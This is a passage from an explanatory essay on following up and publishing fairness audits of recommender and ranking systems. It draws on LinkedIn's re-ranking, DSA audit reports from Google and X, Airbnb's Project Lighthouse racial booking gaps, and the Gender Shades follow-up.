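skew = ln(group's share of the first 100 places ÷ its share of qualified candidates)

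For the worse-off sex in each search, the average skew improved from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, this means that sex's representation rose from about 77 to 99 percent of its proportionate share. However, a worked example in the paper appears to use base 10, which would make the starting point about 55 percent.

The published results do not show whether women received more messages or jobs. The method also takes the recruiter's criteria as given. If a search requires ten years of unbroken experience and this excludes more women than men, the reordered list will reproduce the imbalance. The simple version that LinkedIn used is guaranteed to meet the minimums only for up to three groups. Combining sex with several age bands would require one of the paper's other algorithms.

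*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a later paper led by a LinkedIn researcher, argues that auditing each model separately can miss unfairness in the system as a whole. The researchers measure how well the complete system serves different groups of users, and adjust its parts together to improve both usefulness and equality. The paper is not a follow-up to the 2018 test, so it does not show whether recruiters' lists have stayed representative.

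### Measuring again

After a live test and launch, the auditor should repeat the original measurement on new data. A smaller gap does not prove that the repair worked. Suppose a job site has the same true gap of 3 points in each of 20 cities, and chance makes each measurement vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On average, the city with the largest measured gap will show almost 8 points. If the company makes a repair there and measures again, the gap will probably shrink towards 3 points even if the repair did nothing. The auditor should therefore compare the old and new rankings over the same weeks.

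The retest should include a measure that the repair did not directly target. For LinkedIn's method, this could be the number of messages each sex receives. The auditor should report the amounts for each group as well as the ratio, so that readers can see whether the ratio improved only because the better-off group now gets less.

### Who has to act, and by when

A finding can easily go unrepaired if everyone assumes that another team will deal with it. Each finding needs a deadline, a retest date and a named owner with the authority to change the faulty stage. On the job site, the head of the ranking team should own findings about the scoring model, because a fairness adviser could not order the change. If the owner refuses a repair, the record should give the reasons and the name of the person who accepted the remaining gap.

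EU law requires part of this follow-up. According to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report describing how it will carry out each one. If it declines a recommendation, it must explain why in the report and describe any alternative measures it has taken to correct the breach.

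Google's 2025 report covers Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. EY found that the services had failed 21 of the 352 duties it audited. Google had already repaired 18 of these failures, including nine that dated from the first year's audit. Some of its replies to EY give dates for completed repairs, some promise to meet EY's deadline, and others are less definite. For example, when EY suggested letting more YouTube users report illegal content directly from a page, Google replied only that it was considering how far a change was "necessary and appropriate".

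Very little of the report concerns fairness. EY's recommendation on recommender transparency was that Google Maps should name "recency" as a factor in its community feed. On the risk that an app might not work equitably for children with disabilities or learning difficulties, EY asked only for clearer wording. Google changed the wording. EY made one suggestion that would help with any repair, which was to record the target and actual dates for introducing, checking and closing each measure. Google said it would evaluate this.

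X (2025) made ten entries in its implementation report, but had no recommendations to respond to because BDO had made none. X entered "Not applicable" in the fields for planned measures, deadlines, results and reasons for refusal. BDO had given no opinion on how X assessed and reduced its risks, so X had no findings on discrimination to address. BDO stated in the audit report, also on the website of X (2025), that it had not examined the implementation report.

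Promised repairs may therefore not be independently checked until the next audit. In March 2025, for example, Google changed how YouTube handled reports from approved organisations, but EY did not test the new process in that year's audit.

Publishing a refusal at least lets outsiders judge the reasons for it. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected those reasons but could not force Pornhub to introduce the checks. The Commission can use the record if it investigates.

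Staff of the audit firm KPMG report in Compact (2026) that the share of negative conclusions in DSA audits fell from 11 percent in the first year to 6 percent in the second. Repairs probably explain some of the fall, but changes in what auditors tested may too. When an audit finds a gap between groups, the next auditor should measure it again instead of relying on the platform's claim to have repaired it.

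## Reporting to the people affected, regulators and the public

The next auditor can repeat a measurement only if the last report described it in full. Most other readers need less detail, but they have decisions of their own to make. DRCF points out that managers want to know whether a system suits its purpose, regulators whether it is legal, and users how it reached decisions about them. For a recommender, the needs might look like this:

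| Reader | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to change a setting, complain or leave | Whether people like them get worse results, and where to complain |
| Providers | Whether to change the item, appeal or sell elsewhere | How much exposure similar items get, and which causes they can influence |
| The company's board | Whether to delay a launch or pay for a repair | The size of the harm, the legal risk, the cost and the person responsible |
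| Regulators | Whether to investigate | The full evidence, and the legal duty it bears on |
| Researchers | Whether to trust the finding | Definitions, sample sizes and enough detail to repeat the test |
| The public | Whether to demand stricter rules | A short result they can compare with other years and companies |

### What users and providers want to know

Users may not realise that a recommender can be unfair to providers. In *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), very few of the people asked about unfair recommendations had thought about them before. After a short discussion, many considered the issue important, but most were still unsure how a fairness goal would affect their own recommendations. A music service that promotes little-known artists should therefore tell listeners that it does so, and roughly how many of their recommendations this changes.

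Providers have more specific requests. *Recommend Me?* (Smith, Satwani and colleagues, 2024) reports some from Smith's focus groups with content creators and dating app users. Creators wanted to know why a platform had removed a post, what makes a post succeed and when the algorithm changes. A platform had removed one creator's video as "too sexual", although it showed her dancing fully clothed. Dating app users wanted to know why the app showed their profiles to certain people, especially people outside their stated preferences. The group was small and mostly white and female, so other providers may have different priorities.

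One dating app user said that a glimpse of how things work would make an app seem fairer, "Even if it isn't." A company could therefore win trust with explanations alone, so it should publish measured results alongside them. The same user worried that a platform could meet a fairness target by driving away the group it was supposed to protect. Publishing the number of people in each group would reveal this.

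Existing tools offer providers little of this. YouTube Studio gives creators figures on who watches their videos but, according to *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, no detailed information on how the recommender treats them.

Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, tried to fill this gap. They trained three recommenders on film ratings and music listening data, and measured each item's exposure as the share of users whose top ten recommendations included it. They then trained a second model to predict that exposure from up to eight features of the item and its audience. Its predictions accounted for 83 to 93 percent of the variation in exposure between items. On the film data, two recommenders mostly favoured films that often appeared in the histories of similar users, while the third mostly favoured popular films.

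The results suggest that a musician can do little to influence the algorithm. The only features a provider could influence were the release year and, for music, how energetic and instrumental a track was, and these made almost no difference. Popularity and the listening habits of similar users mattered, but only the platform can change how much they count. The recommenders learned only from who had listened to what, so a service that also analyses the sound might behave differently.

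The predictions may also look better than they are. Several features describe only the users who received an item, and Varasteh and Burke set these features to zero when nobody received it, which reveals that the item had no exposure. They reply that popularity does not have this problem and was still the strongest factor for one recommender in both datasets. They have not yet tested the explanations with providers.

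An accurate explanation can still hide unfairness. A music service might tell a singer that her songs get little exposure because few people have played them. But if the service has shown women's songs less often for years, it helped cause that low popularity. She therefore needs to know both why her exposure is low and how women's exposure compares with men's.

### What a usable report contains

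A report should start by stating which recommender, groups and dates the audit covered, and what it left out and why. Readers should not have to search BDO's 86-page audit of X to learn that BDO did not test how X assessed its risks. The report should also name who paid for the audit, who chose the auditor and what access the auditor had, including any request the company refused. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would let an audited company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the report listed the changes the company asked for, readers could more easily check whether the company had kept to that limit.

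The report should next give the metrics and thresholds, with the date they were set. Holznagel considers the benchmarks that platforms set for themselves to be among the useful disclosures in the first DSA audits, because outsiders can dispute a benchmark once they know it. The results should give the amount each group received, the number of people and the margin of error, as well as the ratio.

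Counts also need a total to compare them with. TikTok disclosed in 2026 that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that covered all such videos on the platform. Similarly, a job site that reports correcting 4,000 unfair rankings needs to estimate how many it missed, so that readers can judge what share it corrected.

The rest of the report should cover unresolved problems, the date and owner of each repair, and changes since the last report. If the auditor has changed a metric, the report should give one period's results under both the old and new versions. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the system improved or the measurement changed.

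Here is how an invented job site might report one problem:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | The ranking puts candidates with career breaks too low, which mostly affects women |
| Scope | Profiles that met the requirements of accounting vacancies in March 2026: 12,000 women and 14,000 men. Ethnicity not tested, because the site has no labels |
| Auditor | In-house team with access to all logs and the scoring model. A university statistician checked the results for a fixed fee |
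| Metric | Women's average monthly recruiter views ÷ men's. Below 0.95 is a failure. Fixed on 12 January |
| First result | 88 views for women, 100 for men. Ratio 0.88 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.90): fail |
| Harm | With one interview per 50 views, each woman loses about three interviews a year |
| Cause | Profiles with a break of over six months got about half the views of similar profiles. 30% of women and 6% of men had such a break |
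| Repair | The head of ranking removed the length of breaks from the model. In a randomised trial in May, the ratio was 0.88 with the old ranking and 0.96 with the new one. Launched on 22 June |
| Retest | September, new data: 92 views for women, 96 for men. Ratio 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98): improved, but not yet shown to pass |
| Unresolved | Recruiters can still filter out people with career breaks. On 3 August the head of search declined to remove the filter because some jobs require recent practice |
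| Next step | The head of ranking will investigate the remaining gap by 30 November. Retest in January 2027 with three months of data |

The retest does not count as a pass because the interval extends below 0.95. The site could truthfully announce in a press release that it had closed two-thirds of the gap, without mentioning that it had not passed the retest. On average, women gained four views and men lost four, so the site did not close the gap merely by giving men fewer views.

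Candidates need only a few lines of this. The site could tell those with career breaks that it had shown their profiles too rarely, that it changed the ranking on 22 June, that they don't need to edit their profiles, and where they can complain.

### One report or a running record

If the job site had published only one report, readers in April would have learned about the failure but not the repair, while a report in October might have mentioned only the improvement. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposals concern the safety of advanced AI, warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those no longer hold. The job site's retest, for example, would lapse when the site replaced its scoring model.

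Continuous reporting has drawbacks too. Readers may react to random changes in weekly figures, and a company that can edit a live page can delete an old failure without readers noticing. A better system would keep a dated entry for each problem, which the company could add to but not overwrite, and have the auditor sign a fixed report once a year. Under EU law, platforms already submit their reasons for each moderation decision to a public database and publish their risk assessments yearly, but they do not have to give reasons for ordinary ranking decisions.

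### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home-rental site, has published racial gaps for two separate years. It developed Project Lighthouse with the civil rights group Color Of Change and launched it in the United States in 2020. An outside partner looks at guests' first names and profile photos and records which race they suggest. According to Airbnb, a specialised team at the company receives these judgements only after anything that could link them to an account has been removed. Perceived race is suitable for auditing prejudice among hosts, as it would be for recruiters.

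Airbnb makes its data less precise, according to a case study by HKS Spotlight. If three guests had 2, 3 and 5 accepted requests, Airbnb might record the average, 3.33, for each of them, so that nobody could pick out one guest by their number. The method, p-sensitive k-anonymity, requires at least k people to share each combination of values and at least p different races among them.

The main metric is the booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed booking after a guest clicks "Reserve". The success rates below come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), and the failure rates follow from them:

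| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Black guests' failure rate ÷ white guests' | 1.46 | 1.37 |

A report should give the gap between groups both in percentage points and as a relative difference. Airbnb emphasised that the gap had nearly halved, which was true in percentage points. But guests perceived as Black were still 37 percent more likely to have a booking fail, compared with 46 percent two years earlier. The relative difference shrank much less because bookings failed less often for everyone.

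Chance is unlikely to explain the 2021 gap. Airbnb disclosed in 2022 that the 2021 rates came from a random sample of 750,000 requests. If the requests were independent, and a tenth came from guests perceived as Black and half from guests perceived as white, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points. Airbnb published no margin of error for either year, and the 2024 update gives no sample size for 2023.

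Airbnb's 2022 announcement also gave the 2021 success rate of Latino guests as 94.4 percent, but the 2024 update gives it as 93.4 percent. Fortune (2022) had already reported the lower figure, so the announcement may contain a typing error. A list of corrections would have shown which figure is correct.

The causes of the improvement are less clear. Airbnb had earlier stopped showing hosts a guest's photo before the host accepted a booking, and found that this removed only about a fifth of the gap at the time. In November 2022 it made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them book without a host's approval. It also made pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered. Airbnb credits these changes among other factors but does not estimate how much each contributed. Travel in 2021 was also unusual because of the pandemic.

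The metric starts when a guest clicks "Reserve", so it cannot show whether Black hosts' homes rank lower in Airbnb's search results, or whether some guests never try to book because they expect a refusal. The travel news site Skift notes that the figures also leave out the stay itself and customer support.

An average also cannot settle an individual complaint. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reported in July that a Georgia woman was suing Airbnb and a property owner, claiming discrimination because she is Black. Project Lighthouse deliberately breaks the link between perceived race and individual accounts, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular guest was treated unfairly.

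Airbnb published the 2021 figures in December 2022 and the 2023 figures in December 2024. In September 2026, its web page *2024 update* (2024) still listed the 2024 report as the latest, so readers could not tell whether the gap had continued to shrink.

### Publication under the DSA

Article 42 of the DSA, which Prighter reproduces, requires a platform to publish its audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform must also publish its risk assessment, the measures it took against the risks, its response to the audit and information about any consultations. The European Commission provides templates for the audit report and the response, which make it easier to find the same item in different companies' documents.

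The information can be old by the time it appears. The 2025 audit of Google Play covered the year from June 2024, and the 2025 risk reports came out around November. A fault from June 2024 could therefore have been about 17 months old when the public first read about it. KPMG found no published audit from the shopping site Temu or the pornography site XNXX by December 2025. Both may still have been on time, because the three-month deadline for publishing starts only when a platform receives its audit report.

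Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version. The European Commission wants them to black it out rather than delete it, so that readers can see how much is missing. Information counts as confidential only if a limited number of people know it, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. The platform must explain each redaction to its national regulator.

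In the first round, TikTok and X visibly blacked out parts of their risk assessments, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. Most other platforms seemed to publish theirs in full, or at least without clearly marked omissions. The Commission's rule matters because readers cannot tell a complete report from one with unmarked omissions.

Even complete documents are hard to use. Scott and Jahangir call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". In 2026 their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of risk assessments, audits and platforms' responses. Readers can connect it to an AI assistant, ask a question and get passages with page references.

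The library's search matches exact words, so a search for "discrimination" can miss a passage in a fairness audit about "unequal treatment". The text it searches can also contain errors, particularly in tables and footnotes, where auditors often put measured gaps and their qualifications. Platforms could avoid this problem by also publishing their results as data files.

### Does publication change behaviour?

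The best-known evidence that public reporting can lead companies to fix their systems comes from face analysis. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* study named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, whose software guessed a person's sex from a photo and made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

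The comparison suggests that naming a company pushes it to act, but nobody chose the companies at random, and the named ones might have improved anyway. The audit also had advantages that many recommender audits lack. It produced one clear number for each company, anyone with the same photos could repeat it, and the companies could reduce the errors without taking anything from other users. Raman and colleagues cite the audit as one of a few cases in which disclosure changed what companies did.

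Newer evidence on whether publishing results leads companies to act is mixed. Airbnb's gap narrowed after it published the first figures, but it had changed Instant Book the month before. Its own measurements and pressure from civil rights groups may therefore have mattered more than public reaction to the report. Expecting to have to publish could still have encouraged it to act.

The DSA reports give less reason for optimism. In *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, an analysis for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Arning found no relevant progress between the first and second rounds, although the organisation had recommended improvements after the first. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* describes a review of the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X published from 2023 to 2025. The first round lacked solid data on whether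 safeguards worked. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments*, by the group that did the review, still asks platforms to support their claims with evidence and explain how outside feedback affected their decisions.

These critics judge what companies write, so their findings do not prove that the recommenders stayed the same. But publication puts little pressure on a company if readers cannot find a number that should improve. A company can repeat the same description of its procedures every year much more easily than it can report a measured gap that has missed its target twice.

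### Objections to publishing

A company's lawyers may oppose publishing a gap because doing so can lead to lawsuits, but staying silent did not protect Meta in the Dutch and French cases over job adverts. A regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that published and fixed a gap before anyone complained, as long as the people harmed could still claim compensation.

Information about rankings can also help people manipulate them. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* points out that a web search for "YouTube algorithm" already brings up thousands of results from firms and others offering to help creators exploit it. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to creators who can pay for advice. Still, a creator who learns exactly how much replies count towards ranking has a reason to provoke arguments. Platforms can tell all providers the main ranking factors and how much exposure similar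 items get, and share exact weights only with auditors and regulators.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold results for very small groups, but not to hide that the audit failed to test those groups properly. Trade secrets can justify withholding code, but they hardly justify withholding the gap between groups. The Commission's third condition requires an interest that deserves protection, and avoiding embarrassment over unfair treatment is unlikely to qualify.

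Regulators do read these reports. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the Commission and national regulators searched the first year's documents for the most prominent and recurrent risks. Few members of the public will read an 86-page report, but a journalist, a rival or a claimant's lawyer may need only one page.

Most of these objections concern who sees which details, so they support tiered disclosure more than secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. The DSA has a similar arrangement, and Google Play's published audit is labelled "Non-Confidential Version".

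Companies may move any awkward findings into the confidential version. The public version should therefore always include the groups compared, the gap with its margin of error, the threshold used to judge it, the status of each repair and what the auditor could not test. Approved researchers could see the detailed data under confidentiality rules. The auditor should also sign the public version and confirm that nothing the company removed would change a conclusion.
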